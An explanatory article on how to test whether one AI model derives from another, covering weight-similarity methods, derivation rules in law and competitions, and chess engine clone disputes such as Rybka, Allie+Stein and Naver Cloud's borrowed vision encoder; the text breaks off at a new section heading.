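# Proving that one AI model derives from another: methods, evidence and lessons from chess engine clones

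## What it means to build one model from another

Model provenance testing aims to determine whether a developer built one AI model from another. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2025) counts a suspect model as derived if it was made by further processing a source model, and as unrelated if it was trained independently from scratch. Computer chess has had similar disputes for decades. In 1989 the organisers of a world championship for microcomputers excluded the program Quickstep after four rounds as an unauthorised version of another program, Mephisto Almeria (van den Herik, Plaat et al., *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*).

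AI developers commonly build on other people's models. Hugging Face, the main website for publishing AI models, hosts more than two million of them, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer of intermediaries there who compress, retrain and repackage other people's models. Much of this reuse is open and permitted, but it is poorly documented. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) studied 317,133 language models on the site and found that uploaders had left more than half of the entries for licence and method of reuse empty.

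### How a chess engine works

A chess program consists of a user interface, databases of openings and endgames, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. The last two make up the engine.

The search starts from the position on the board and generates the legal moves, the replies to each move, and so on to some depth, which gives a tree of possible positions. The evaluation function then assigns a number to the position at the end of each line, for example +1.5 if White is ahead by the equivalent of a pawn and a half. The program works backwards from these numbers, keeping the highest among the continuations when White is to move and the lowest when Black is to move, until every move available now has a value. The usual algorithm, alpha-beta, reaches the same result with less work because it drops a line as soon as one good reply by the opponent rules it out. Alpha-beta is not patented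 and any programmer may use it, so finding it in two engines is no sign of copying.

The evaluation function is more individual. In older engines it was roughly a weighted sum,

E(position) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f measures some feature of the position and each w states how much that feature counts. Typical features are the number of squares a knight can reach, doubled or isolated pawns, a rook on the seventh rank, and the number of pieces attacking the squares around a king. A programmer chose the features and either set the values by hand or tuned them in test games.

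In August 2020 the free chess engine Stockfish gained a second way to evaluate positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the older function as computing its result from chess concepts "handcrafted by experts", and the new one as a neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. The same alpha-beta search could use either function. The network raised Stockfish's rating by more than 80 Elo points, enough to score about 61 per cent against the older version.

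### What weights are, and why two training runs differ

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a large table of other numbers and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. In the language models at issue here, a typical block computes

y = x + W₂ φ(W₁x),

where x is the incoming list, φ is the non-linear function, and W₁ and W₂ are the tables. The entries of these tables are the weights. A large language model has billions of them, and together they turn a stretch of text into a probability for every word or word fragment (a token) that might come next.

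Developers produce the weights by training rather than writing them by hand. They fill the tables with random numbers once, then repeat the same steps a very large number of times: run text through the network, measure how badly it predicted each next token, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A second run from scratch starts from other random numbers and normally takes the data in another order, so it ends with different weights. Swapping two units within a layer, together with their connections, also changes the tables but leaves exactly the same computation. A vast number of different tables can therefore do the same job, and chance strongly affects which of them a run produces.

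In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model's starting point survives training. They trained small language models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights. Then they fed random input to the trained and untrained networks and compared the responses of the last internal layer. All four trained models showed a small but statistically significant correlation with their own starting networks, and no significant correlation with the starting networks of other seeds.

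Outputs are less dependable than weights in this respect. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, is enough for a classifier to tell the resulting models' texts apart, but that the influence of the initial weights shrinks as training goes on. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions converged early in training, then diverged sharply. Those of the larger models later slowly converged again, but those of the smaller models never did. Two honest developers who train large models on similar data may therefore end up with models that give similar answers.

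Their weights would still differ. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) computes a similarity score from weights alone. The score is 1 for a model compared with itself and about 0 for unrelated models. The paper compares Llama 2, which Meta published in 2023, with seven models that other developers trained independently on the same architecture. All seven scored below 0.001.

### Ways of making one model from another

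Fine-tuning is the most common way to build one model from another. The developer loads the parent's weights and continues training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as sample conversations that turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. In symbols, θ(child) = FineTune(θ(parent), D), where θ is the full set of weights and D is the new data. Repeated fine-tuning produces a family tree of models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formally defines this tree as having one root, which is not itself fine-tuned, and exactly one parent for every other model. LoRA, a variant that needs less computing power, leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, which the developer can later merge into the main ones.

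Continued pretraining works like fine-tuning but uses far more data, often to add a language or a field of knowledge. No sharp line separates the two, but continued pretraining changes the weights more. In Thakur and Khoury's comparison, two chat models fine-tuned from Llama 2 scored 0.995 and 0.996 against it. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 much further on program code, scored 0.336. That is still far above the score of any unrelated model, but the similarity clearly fades as developers add more training.

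Compression makes a model smaller or reduces the computation needed to run it. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Pruning deletes weights or whole units that contribute little. Both leave most of the parent's structure in place.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models, θ = λθ(A) + (1 − λ)θ(B). A merged model has more than one parent, so a family tree with one parent per model cannot represent it, and a test against any one parent finds only partial inheritance.

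A developer can also enlarge a model by copying some of its layers to build a deeper network, or padding its tables to build a wider one, and then training the result further. The new model inherits weights from the original but has a different shape. That difference is enough to make some tests unusable. For example, the method of Thakur and Khoury returns "incompatible" unless both models have the same depth and width.

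In distillation, unlike all of these, the developer trains a student model on a teacher's outputs and copies none of its weights. Modern chess engines openly do something similar. The Stockfish project announced in September 2026 that version 19 had learned from hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from Leela, another free engine.

Thakur and Khoury tested which methods leave a trace in the weights. They made descendants of small language models, each with about 30 million weights, and scored each descendant against its source. The average scores were as follows.

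| Method | Carries weights over? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 6 bits | Yes | 0.999 |
| LoRA add-on, folded in | Yes | 0.998 |
| Further training, one pass over the data | Yes | 0.980 |
| Pruning of 30 to 70 per cent of weights | Yes | 0.937 |
| Distillation into a fresh model | No | 0.002 |
| Independent training | No | 0.003 |

These models are tiny and the test used only three sources, so the exact figures will not transfer to large systems, but the gap between the upper four rows and the lower two is very wide. The distilled students' predictions had moved closer to their teachers', but their weights showed no sign of it.

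Papers differ on whether distillation makes one model the child of another. Ajibode and colleagues list it among the methods that create a parent and a child, whereas Thakur and Khoury treat a student trained from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher. A single model can also derive from one model through its weights and from another through distillation. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released several models that it had made by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own model, R1.

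### What an examiner may have to work with

Source code is the text that programmers write, with its names, comments and structure. A compiled program is the same program translated into machine instructions, without the comments and most of the names, so an examiner has to reconstruct the logic. In chess disputes, source code is often available for only one of the two engines, because the engine said to have been copied is open source and the suspect is a commercial product. In the Rybka case of 2011, a panel of the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which runs the World Computer Chess Championship, had to work from the compiled program. Anyone who has a compiled engine can also run it on any number of positions and record its moves.

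The two main kinds of AI dispute differ in the examiner's access to the suspect model. If the developer has published the model, the examiner has weight access and can read every number in it. On Hugging Face, the weights normally come with a configuration file that lists details such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. If the model runs only as an online service, the examiner has query access. Some services return only text, while others also return the probabilities of candidate tokens, which gives the examiner much more to compare. The service may also add hidden instructions or sampling settings that change the model's answers. Access to the source model is seldom a problem because, as Hu and colleagues note, its owner typically runs the test.

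Saved outputs, such as game records, chat transcripts and a provider's logs of past requests, are weaker material because the examiner cannot use them to ask the model new questions. They matter most when someone alleges distillation, because any copying would have happened through requests like those in the provider's logs. In July 2026, US officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distillation over its model Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence.

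Training records would often settle whether one model was built from another. They include the data lists, the logs of the run and the intermediate versions of the weights, and an innocent developer can use them to show that it trained its model from random starting weights. But outsiders rarely see these records, and developers who did not keep them during training cannot produce them afterwards.

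### Why an authority may ask

A licence may require anyone who builds on a model to credit it, share the result on the same terms, or avoid certain uses. A government may reserve public funding for models built at home, which would exclude a retrained foreign model. Export controls on a model's weights would be easy to evade if a lightly modified copy counted as a new product. A ban on a named developer's models may or may not cover a local company's product that started from those weights. Safety duties may also have to cover a model's modified versions, because unsafe behaviour and vulnerabilities can pass to downstream models, as *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) points out.

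### The two possible errors

A test that wrongly identifies an independent model as derived (a false positive) exposes a developer who did the work to an accusation of theft, while one that misses a copy (a false negative) lets the copyist keep the market, the grant or the title. For any given test, raising the threshold for calling models related reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

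Small error rates can still do harm when an authority screens many models. Stemma, a test by Zhang and colleagues that needs only query access, found 87.8 per cent of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unrelated ones. Suppose an agency applied it at those rates to 10,000 models, of which 50 derived from the source. It would correctly flag about 44 models and wrongly flag about 100, so more than two thirds of the flagged models would not derive from the source.

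The false positive rate is hard to establish because it depends on the control models, which are known to be unrelated. Thakur and Khoury call a pair related if it scores higher than every control. With n suitable controls, this rule guarantees only that an independent model has at most a 1 in n + 1 chance of being called related. Their Llama 2 comparison used seven controls, so the guaranteed limit is one in eight, however wide the gap in scores. Their score is also symmetric, so it shows that two models are related but not whether the suspect came from the source, the source from the suspect, or both from a third model. Establishing the direction requires release dates and other records.

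### Where the comparison with chess stops

The evaluation function of an older chess engine was readable logic written by a person. One classical rule for king safety adds up a value for each piece that attacks squares near the king, based on the type of piece, and multiplies the sum by a factor that grows with the number of attackers. An examiner who finds this rule in two engines can explain it to a judge and ask whether the second programmer would have arrived at the same formula alone. The examiner can't do this with a single weight, because nobody chose its value or can say what it is for. Evidence from weights is therefore statistical and measures how much more alike two models are than unrelated models tend to be.

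Matching weights are no weaker as evidence of derivation than matching code. Chess programmers read the same books and each other's published code, so two of them may well decide independently to reward a rook on the seventh rank, whereas independent training runs do not arrive at the same billions of weights. But an examiner comparing weights cannot point to a line and say what was taken. The same is now true of chess engines, at least at the top. Stockfish removed its handwritten evaluation in version 16.1, released in 2024, and now evaluates positions with neural networks alone.

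## How rules define a derived program or model

If two engines share a formula for king safety, or two models share weights, the rule applied determines whether the later one counts as derived. Rules differ on which parts matter and how much a developer may take, and some allow copying if the developer declares it. In several disputes the two sides agreed on most of the facts, and the wording of the rule decided the result.

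### Original work and close derivatives

The ICGA's Tournament Rule 2 covers derived programs at the World Computer Chess Championship. Van den Herik and colleagues, including the association's president, David Levy, reprint the version that applied until 2013. It required every program to be the original work of the developers who entered it. Teams whose code derived from or included other people's game-playing code had to name the authors or the source on the submission form. The tournament director could also exclude "close derivatives" of other programs after taking expert advice. The rule gave one example of closeness, "playing nearly all moves the same".

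These requirements are hard to reconcile. The rule about naming other authors makes sense only if a program may contain their code, but the rule that work must be original, taken literally, would exclude such a program.

Even the requirement to name other authors led to a misunderstanding. At the 2006 championship in Turin, the ICGA excluded Lion++ 1.5 after four rounds because two experts who inspected it separately concluded that it was not original work. Its programmers had credited Fabien Letouzey, the author of the engine Fruit, in their code comments. The rule at the time told entrants to name other authors in the "application details", and they had taken "application" to mean the program, not the entry form. The ICGA did not ban them and later accepted the team with a different program.

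The much larger Rybka case raised the question of how much copied code makes a program derivative. In June 2011 the ICGA disqualified Rybka, winner of four world titles, and banned its programmer, Vasik Rajlich, for life. It found that he had used code derived from Fruit and from another open-source engine, Crafty, without declaring it. The news site ChessBase then asked Levy what "derivative" meant, and whether a programmer had to declare six copied lines, or twelve, or 200, or some percentage of the playing code.

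Levy declined to set a numerical limit on copying. He compared the rule to the United States Constitution, which is also open to interpretation, and said that reasonable people could decide when copying had gone too far. He thought the function of the copied code mattered more than its length. He considered copying a whole procedure for evaluating pawns too much, but thought one clever line would probably go unnoticed.

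This refusal is sensible because with a fixed limit, copyists would know exactly how much they could take, and the length of a passage is a poor guide to its value. But it leaves honest entrants near the boundary unable to find out in advance where it lies. Levy answered that they should declare what they had used and let the ICGA decide. He added that a declaration alone would not have been enough for Rybka. Rajlich would also have needed Letouzey's permission, and the ICGA would then have admitted only one engine based on Fruit.

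Van den Herik and colleagues define "derived" as "direct translation or direct re-expression of code", and they say the ICGA's Rybka investigation followed this definition. It covers more than literal copying. Letouzey described Strelka, an engine that appeared in 2007, as a complete rewrite of Fruit's algorithms, similar to a translation. He knew of no legal problem with it, because an individual had typed all the code afresh. Under the ICGA's definition, a rewrite that followed Fruit's code that closely could still be derived.

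The same definition leaves out distillation, which now matters a great deal. Van den Herik and colleagues noted that a programmer could use machine learning to build a model of a competitor's engine, and asked whether the result would be derived from that engine. They chose the narrow reading "for the moment", under which it would not be, and accepted that a more precise definition might be needed later. An engine distilled from a rival might still have been covered by the example about playing the same moves.

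### What changed in 2013

The revised Rule 2 still begins by requiring original work, but it now expressly permits code and data from other sources if the entrants have a legal right to use them. Developers must declare data as well as code, and must name all the other developers they know of. The director may now exclude "undeclared derivatives", but only if the derivation is close enough "to constitute unfair competition". The revision also removed the example about identical moves and added rights to test and inspect entries.

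The old wording allowed the director to exclude a close derivative even if its authors had declared everything. The new wording applies this power to derivatives that an entrant has failed to declare, although a declared program must still count as original work. The standard of unfair competition also depends partly on the effect on rivals, which comparing two programs cannot measure by itself.

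Neither version of the rule matches copyright law. The ICGA asked Krzysztof Siewicz, an expert on open-source licensing, to review the Rybka findings. He concluded that the use of Fruit's code, as the panel described it, broke Fruit's licence and most probably infringed copyright too. But he stressed that Rule 2, in the form that applied to Rybka, was stricter than both the licence and copyright law. It allowed the ICGA to reject a close derivative even if its programmer had named every author and published the source code.

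The difference arises because copyright protects the expression of an idea, such as the text of a program, but leaves the idea itself free for anyone to use. An algorithm may count as an idea. A programmer who studies an engine's algorithm and writes a new program to carry it out may therefore produce an engine that chooses nearly all the same moves without infringing copyright. Siewicz doubted that similar moves would always indicate a derivative in the copyright sense. The programmer would still have had to supply the information that Rule 2 required, and would have risked exclusion from the tournament. Siewicz saw nothing improper in this, because a competition may set a higher standard of originality than the law does. A finding against an engine under Rule 2 therefore does not prove copyright infringement.

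### Two parts out of three

When Albert Silver entered Deus X in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online competition between engines, in 2018, TCEC tried the kind of precise rule that Levy had avoided. After a day of confusion about where Deus X came from, Silver explained in Chessdom's *Statements by Deus X and Leela Chess Zero authors* that he had trained the network himself, using only games played by humans. He ran the network with Lc0, the Leela project's engine, and the training code also came from Leela. The Leela team accepted this statement and the credit it gave them, and Deus X played in Season 13 alongside Lc0.

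TCEC then wrote a definition, which Chessdom's *TCEC Season 14* published in November 2018. It divided a neural engine into three parts:

1. the code for training the network
2. the network itself, with its file of weights
3. the program that executes the network.

An engine counted as unique, and could take part, if at least two of these were its own. Deus X did not qualify, as Silver confirmed, because only its network was unique. TCEC's rules committee discussed an exception for derivatives of Lc0, since one had already played, but the proposal did not pass the vote.

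That result required no similarity test, because Silver had stated where each part came from. But it fits badly with how AI researchers usually understand derivation. Deus X was ineligible even though Silver had trained its weights on his own data. A programmer who wrote new training code and a new playing program could have used an exact copy of Leela's network and still been eligible.

A harder case, Allie+Stein, followed within months. It combined Adam Treat's playing program, Allie, with Mark Jordan's network, Leelenstein. In Chessdom's *Allie+Stein, the new neural network based engine entering TCEC S15* (2019), Jordan said that two of the three parts, the program and the network, were new. He conceded the third, the training scripts, which were a modified version of Leela's. Training had started from random weights and used mostly games between other programs, with some of Leela's games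 added. The network was therefore not derived from Leela's under the definition that Hu and colleagues use for AI models, although it had learned partly from Leela's play.

Critics attacked all three parts. Dietrich Kappe, who trained chess networks himself, posted as dkappe in *Will TCEC need to rewrite their rules?* and pointed out that Allie contained an important piece of Lc0's code and that the network had used Leela's training code and some of its data. He wrote that one could argue the engine qualified in none of the three areas. He was objecting to the vagueness of "unique", not to Allie. Treat replied that several accepted engines, including Lc0, shared nearly identical code for looking up endgames, and that nobody thought them less original because of it.

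Alexander Lyashuk, a member of the Lc0 team, went further in September 2019 and called Allie+Stein a clone under TCEC's own rule. He made the claim in *My failed attempt to change TCEC NN clone rules*, posting as crem, when Allie had a good chance of reaching the final. Another forum member went through the three parts and gave Allie+Stein one out of three.

Part of Lyashuk's case concerned the playing program. Allie used Lc0's "backend", the code that runs the network on a graphics card, and according to Lyashuk, Allie had no neural-network code of its own. He estimated that 90 per cent of the code changes that had strengthened Lc0 over the previous year were in this backend. A rival that reused it got those improvements without having to develop them, so the Lc0 team was in effect competing against its own work. But Treat reported that the developer who had written the graphics-card code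 was happy for Allie to use it, and Kappe compared the backend to a shared mathematics library, which has nothing to do with chess.

The other part concerned the network. Lyashuk argued that Stein had the same architecture as Lc0's network and differed only in its weights. He compared this to retuning the constants in Stockfish's evaluation, which nobody would call writing a new evaluation. Kappe answered that a model trained on different data, in a different way, is a different model. If architecture were the test, he added, the other programs would all count as derived from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose published design they had followed. Lyashuk accepted much of this last point, writing that under a two-of-three rule Lc0's own network was a clone of AlphaZero's or close to one.

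Kappe makes the stronger argument about the network. Stein's weights came from a separate training run, so they were not Leela's, even though the architecture was the same. Lyashuk's point about the backend is stronger, but the rule could not account for it, because it classed a playing program as either unique or not, and Allie's was partly borrowed. The rule also counted the three parts equally, however much work each took. Lyashuk said that anyone could write a training script in an hour or two. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the Go program from which the Leela chess project grew, checked his public records and found that his training code had taken two weeks.

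TCEC let Allie+Stein play and kept the rule unchanged for the following season, but had dropped it by late 2020. *TCEC has no rules regarding engine uniqueness or data training* (Birchfield) reproduces the Season 20 rules, which set a minimum strength and left invitations to the organisers. TCEC also adopted guidelines for engines with the small evaluation networks that Stockfish had made popular. These treated the network code as a shared library that anyone could use, but asked developers to generate all training data with their own engine's search or evaluation, which was in effect a rule against distillation. TCEC removed the guidelines in October 2021, which allowed Stockfish to compete using networks trained on Leela's data (Birchfield, 2021, *TCEC has removed its NNUE Guidelines*).

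Copying remained unacceptable after the uniqueness rule ended. By June 2021 TCEC had disqualified Houdini, a four-time champion, for "covertly containing copied code", according to a notice quoted in *will Tcec allow Stockfish with a Leela net to play?* (2021). The objection was partly to the secrecy, as with the ICGA's revision.

### Naver Cloud and the borrowed encoder

In January 2026 Naver Cloud, part of the internet company Naver, lost its place in a South Korean government programme because of a similar argument. The Ministry of Science and ICT was giving five teams computing power, data and other support to build the country's own AI models, and Naver Cloud led one of the teams. It released its first two models under the programme on 29 December 2025 (NAVER, 2025). HyperCLOVA X 32B Think reasons in text and can interpret images, while HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni can take in and produce text,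 images and sound.

A model that interprets images needs a vision encoder, a smaller network that turns a picture into lists of numbers the language model can process along with words. Press reports differ on which version of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, supplied Naver's encoder. Naver's technical reports, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), both name Qwen2.5-VL.

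The two reports say Naver adopted the encoder's architecture, which alone would not make its model a derived one. But the account of the smaller model's training implies that Naver also used the encoder's weights. In the first stage of connecting the encoder, Naver held it fixed and trained only a small adapter between it and the language model, which would be pointless if the encoder's weights were still random. Korean press reports put the cosine similarity between Naver's encoder weights and Qwen's at about 99.5 per cent, where 100 per cent means that one set of numbers is an exact multiple of the other. This figure did not resolve any dispute, because Naver did not deny using the encoder.

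The ministry announced its decision on 15 January. It had assessed originality from technical, policy and ethical angles, The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reported. The technical requirement allowed a team to use open-source tools but obliged it to train its model from scratch, end to end. The policy requirement was that no outside licence could restrict control of the model. Naver met the policy requirement because the encoders' licences imposed no such restriction, but it failed the technical one because it had not developed the model from newly initialised weights. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team starting from an open model should have reset the weights completely and rebuilt them with data it had secured itself.

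Ryu gave journalists a slightly different reason, in answers published in translation in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). He said that using outside encoders was common practice, and that the problem was that Naver had used the weights "in a frozen state", without updating them. Naver's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, however, describes the vision encoder as unfrozen throughout training, so that it could learn Korean landmarks and script. In the smaller model, Naver froze the vision encoder only in the first stage of connecting it. Naver kept the smaller model's audio encoder, also taken from earlier work, frozen throughout, so Ryu's description fits that component much better.

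The reported similarity is compatible with Naver's version. A frozen copy would match exactly, while one that had received modest further training could well score 99.5 per cent. The discrepancy matters if the test is whether Naver updated the weights, but not if the test is new initialisation, because an encoder that starts from Qwen's weights fails that test however long Naver trains it. The ministry gave both reasons, and a company planning its next model would need to know which one applied.

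In its defence, Naver told the ministry that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed one made up only a small share of the model. The technical report gives some support to this. Naver trained the language model that forms the bulk of the system in four stages, and the first stage alone used six trillion tokens. Under a rule that counted parts, as TCEC's did, the model might well have passed. Naver's explanation arrived after the ministry had finished its evaluation, and the ministry did not consider it. The ministry also noted that Naver had not asked about encoders beforehand.

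The strict reading has some merit, because the programme was meant to give Korean teams experience of training models themselves. Ryu objected to "free-riding on someone else's training experience", and a team that borrows its encoder does not learn how to train one, even if the encoder is a small part of the model. But the ministry's published reasons concern only the encoders, and Naver had borrowed other things too. It had fine-tuned a small Qwen model to judge the quality of Korean documents and choose its training data, and had adapted an existing open-source tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. One defence is that the document scorer was a tool whose weights are not part of the finished model. Any rule about building from scratch needs a boundary like this, and it would help entrants to have it in writing.

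Three teams went through instead of the planned four. Two of them, Upstage and SK Telecom, had faced complaints about how they credited other people's work, but the ministry treated this as an ethical matter that did not affect eligibility. It promised more specific standards that would score teams on how much of the training they had done themselves. Naver accepted the decision and chose not to reapply. By June 2026 it had built its own vision encoder, which it described in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

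### Definitions in law

Public law tends to use thresholds of computing power, which are easier to define than "close" or "original". The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting how the model was made. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁴, so a fine-tune of 10²² operations would be far below it and further training of 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations would be above it. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for models classed as posing systemic risk and one third of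 10²³ for others.

This rule assigns responsibility for a modified model but doesn't address its ancestry. A heavily retrained model still derives from its parent, but whoever retrained it becomes responsible for the changes. A regulator would need the training records to tell whether a company had crossed the threshold. Comparing weights would not show this, because two training runs can change the weights by similar amounts while using very different amounts of compute.

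In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It announced the framework's withdrawal in May, before most of the requirements took effect. Any threshold of this kind covers fine-tuned copies only if regulators count the original model's training towards the copy's total.

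### Four examples under five rules

The table applies the rules to four imaginary models. For the chess rules, each model is a chess entry. Each model's developer had permission for whatever it used, and the distilled model started from random weights. No authority has ruled on most of these combinations of rule and model, so the table follows the wording of the rules and their makers' explanations.

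| Rule | Light fine-tune | Heavily retrained model | One borrowed component | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICGA Rule 2, before 2013 | Must name the source; may be excluded anyway as a close derivative | Must name the source; exclusion depends on how close it remains | Must name the source; probably not a close derivative | Not derived on the narrow reading, but at risk if it plays nearly all the same moves |
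| ICGA Rule 2, from 2013 | Must declare the source; may still fail as original work | Must declare the source; better claim to be original work | Allowed if declared | Unclear whether the teacher's answers are data to declare |
| TCEC, 2018 | Passes only if training code and playing program are both its own | Passes with one other part of its own, if the new weights count as unique | Passes if the other two parts are its own | Network probably counts as its own; needs one more part |
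| South Korean ministry, 2026 | Fails | Fails unless the weights were reset | Fails if the component keeps its trained weights, as Naver's did | Passes on weights; may fail on independently secured data |
| European Commission, 2025 | Modifier does not become a provider | Modifier becomes a provider above one third of the original compute | One-third test fits poorly; normally a new model with its own provider | One-third test does not apply; a new model |

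## Comparing code when the source is hidden

The ICGA's investigators never saw the source code of Rybka, the world champion engine from 2007 to 2010. Vasik Rajlich had released the engine only as a compiled program, and he probably could not have produced the early source code later. He admitted that he kept no systematic record of earlier versions until Rybka 4, according to *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part four)* (Riis, 2012). Søren Riis, a computer scientist and Rybka forum moderator, wrote the most extensive defence of Rajlich.

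Fabien Letouzey published the source code of Fruit 2.1 in June 2005, and Rybka 1.0 Beta appeared that December. The investigators concentrated on Rybka 1.0 Beta but also examined Rybka 2.3.2a. David Levy recalled in ChessBase's *ICGA/Rybka controversy* (2012) that Rajlich accepted 2.3.2a as a fair substitute for his 2007 championship entry.

### Working back from the compiled program

Searching two compiled programs for identical stretches of bytes is unreliable. Kempelen suggested a tool for this in *Clone detection test*, but another forum member objected that the bytes depend heavily on the compiler. Details of the source code can also be lost in compilation. Garvin gives an example in *The Evidence against Rybka*: Fruit's source code calculates one rook bonus by subtracting one named constant from another, but the compiler does the subtraction in advance and stores only the result.

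Fruit and Rybka also represented the chessboard differently. Fruit used a "mailbox", a list with an entry for each square. Rybka used "bitboards", 64-bit numbers in which each bit stands for one square. A programmer who copied a rule from Fruit would have had to rewrite it for Rybka's board, so the resulting instructions would look different.

The investigators therefore compared what the two programs calculated. Zach Wegner, a chess programmer, and Mark Watkins, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, disassembled Rybka, turning its machine code into a readable list of instructions. They found the parts that evaluate a position, worked out what each calculation did and looked for a counterpart in Fruit's source code.

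To decide which similarities mattered, the panel adapted a test from copyright law called abstraction, filtration and comparison (Watkins, 2013, *A Critical Analysis of the Four Parts of Riis*). An examiner first describes a program at several levels of detail, then sets aside anything that is in the public domain or dictated by efficiency or outside requirements, and compares the rest. For example, nearly every engine penalises isolated pawns, so the examiner sets aside that general idea but may still compare the exact conditions for the penalty.

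### What the investigators matched

The panel's report, which van den Herik and colleagues quote, concluded that nearly all of Rybka 1.0 Beta's evaluation function came from Fruit. It listed identical methods for these parts:

- the piece-square tables of every piece except the king, whose formula was highly similar. These tables give a piece a small bonus or penalty for the square it stands on.
- mobility, measured by counting the squares a knight, bishop, rook or queen attacks
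- king safety, calculated from the number and type of attacking pieces
- isolated, doubled and open pawns, with highly similar rules for backward, candidate and passed pawns
- rooks on open files and rooks or queens on the seventh rank.

The numbers attached to these features mostly differed because Rajlich had tuned them, but some proportions matched. According to *Feb 12 version*, a forum thread about Watkins's analysis, the scales for passed and candidate pawns in both engines rise almost exactly in the ratio 10 to 30 to 60 to 100.

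Watkins also reported matches outside the evaluation. Both engines stored positions they had already searched in records with the same layout, except that Rybka swapped two four-byte fields. In both, the code that controls how the search deepens checked various conditions in the same order. Watkins found no other engine with a similar record layout or with so many matches in the search code.

### How the investigators reached 7.5 standard deviations

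A list of matches means little without knowing how much unrelated engines have in common. Watkins, in *Quantifying Evaluation Features*, proposed measuring this. The examiner lists the evaluation features of engine X and gives engine Y a score for each. The score is 1 if Y has the feature with the same conditions, and typically 0.5 if it has only the same general idea. The examiner then repeats the process from Y's list. With s for the total score and n for the number of features, the overlap is

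overlap(X, Y) = (s(X→Y) + s(Y→X)) / (n(X) + n(Y)).

In Watkins's own example, scores of 13.5 out of 37 and 7.2 out of 23 give 20.7/60, or 34.5 per cent.

Isolated pawns show how the scoring works. Fruit and Rybka both apply a penalty that depends on whether the pawn's file is half-open. Crafty counts the isolated pawns and looks up a penalty for the total. Phalanx bases the penalty on the file, then adjusts it for the opponent's knights and other details. But the small engine Faile uses much the same rule as Fruit and Rybka, so two engines can easily match on one feature without copying.

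The comparison engines were Crafty, Phalanx, Pepito, Faile, RESP and EXchess. Fruit overlapped with Rybka 1.0 Beta by about 74 per cent and with Rybka 2.3.2a by about 64 per cent. To judge an overlap, the examiner subtracts the average overlap of the control pairs and divides the result by their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary. For example, if the controls had a hypothetical average of 30 per cent and a standard deviation of 6 points, a pair at 75 per cent would be 7.5 standard deviations above the average. The panel's summary reported a result of 7.5, and Watkins later gave a range of 6 to 8, based on around 30 comparisons.

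Watkins put the probability of this much overlap between Fruit and Rybka arising by chance at less than one in a million. That is more precise than the data allow. Eight engines form only 28 pairs, and the pairs are not independent observations because each engine appears in seven of them. So few pairs also can't show that overlaps follow a bell curve far from the average. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality allows a result at least 7.5 standard deviations from the average in up to one in 56 cases, even if the average and spread are known exactly. The safe conclusion is that Fruit and Rybka had far more in common than other pairs of engines in the sample.

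Critics attacked the sample and the scoring. In the forum thread *Thoughts on Fruit=Rybka EVAL*, Ed Schröder, who wrote the engine Rebel, argued that good chess programs end up alike because programmers have few workable choices. He wanted the controls to include the strongest engines of 2005, such as Shredder, Junior and Hiarcs. Robert Hyatt, the author of Crafty and one of the investigators, replied by listing many ways to calculate mobility alone. Watkins pointed to Rybka 3, which was also world-class but had a markedly different evaluation, written by Larry Kaufman. According to Watkins, a later analysis by Adam Hair found only a weak link between an engine's strength and its features, and Fruit and Rybka still stood out. These are good replies, but including the engines Schröder named would have answered him more directly.

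Chris Whittington, who supported Rajlich, thought Watkins had not filtered out enough common knowledge. He compared each engine with the whole group and found large overlaps in every case. Watkins, posting as BB+ in *The Evidence against Rybka*, replied that Fruit and Rybka were 3 to 4 standard deviations above the other six even on this measure. Whittington also objected that the method gives a trivial pawn penalty the same weight as a discovery that makes an engine much stronger, and this criticism is harder to answer.

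The statistic is strong evidence against Schröder's explanation that good engines converge independently, but much weaker evidence against Rajlich's account. Rajlich had said publicly that he went through Fruit's source code "forwards and backwards and took many things", and he maintained that what he took were ideas. A programmer who studied Fruit closely and then wrote new code for the same features would also score far above the controls.

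### Leftovers from Crafty

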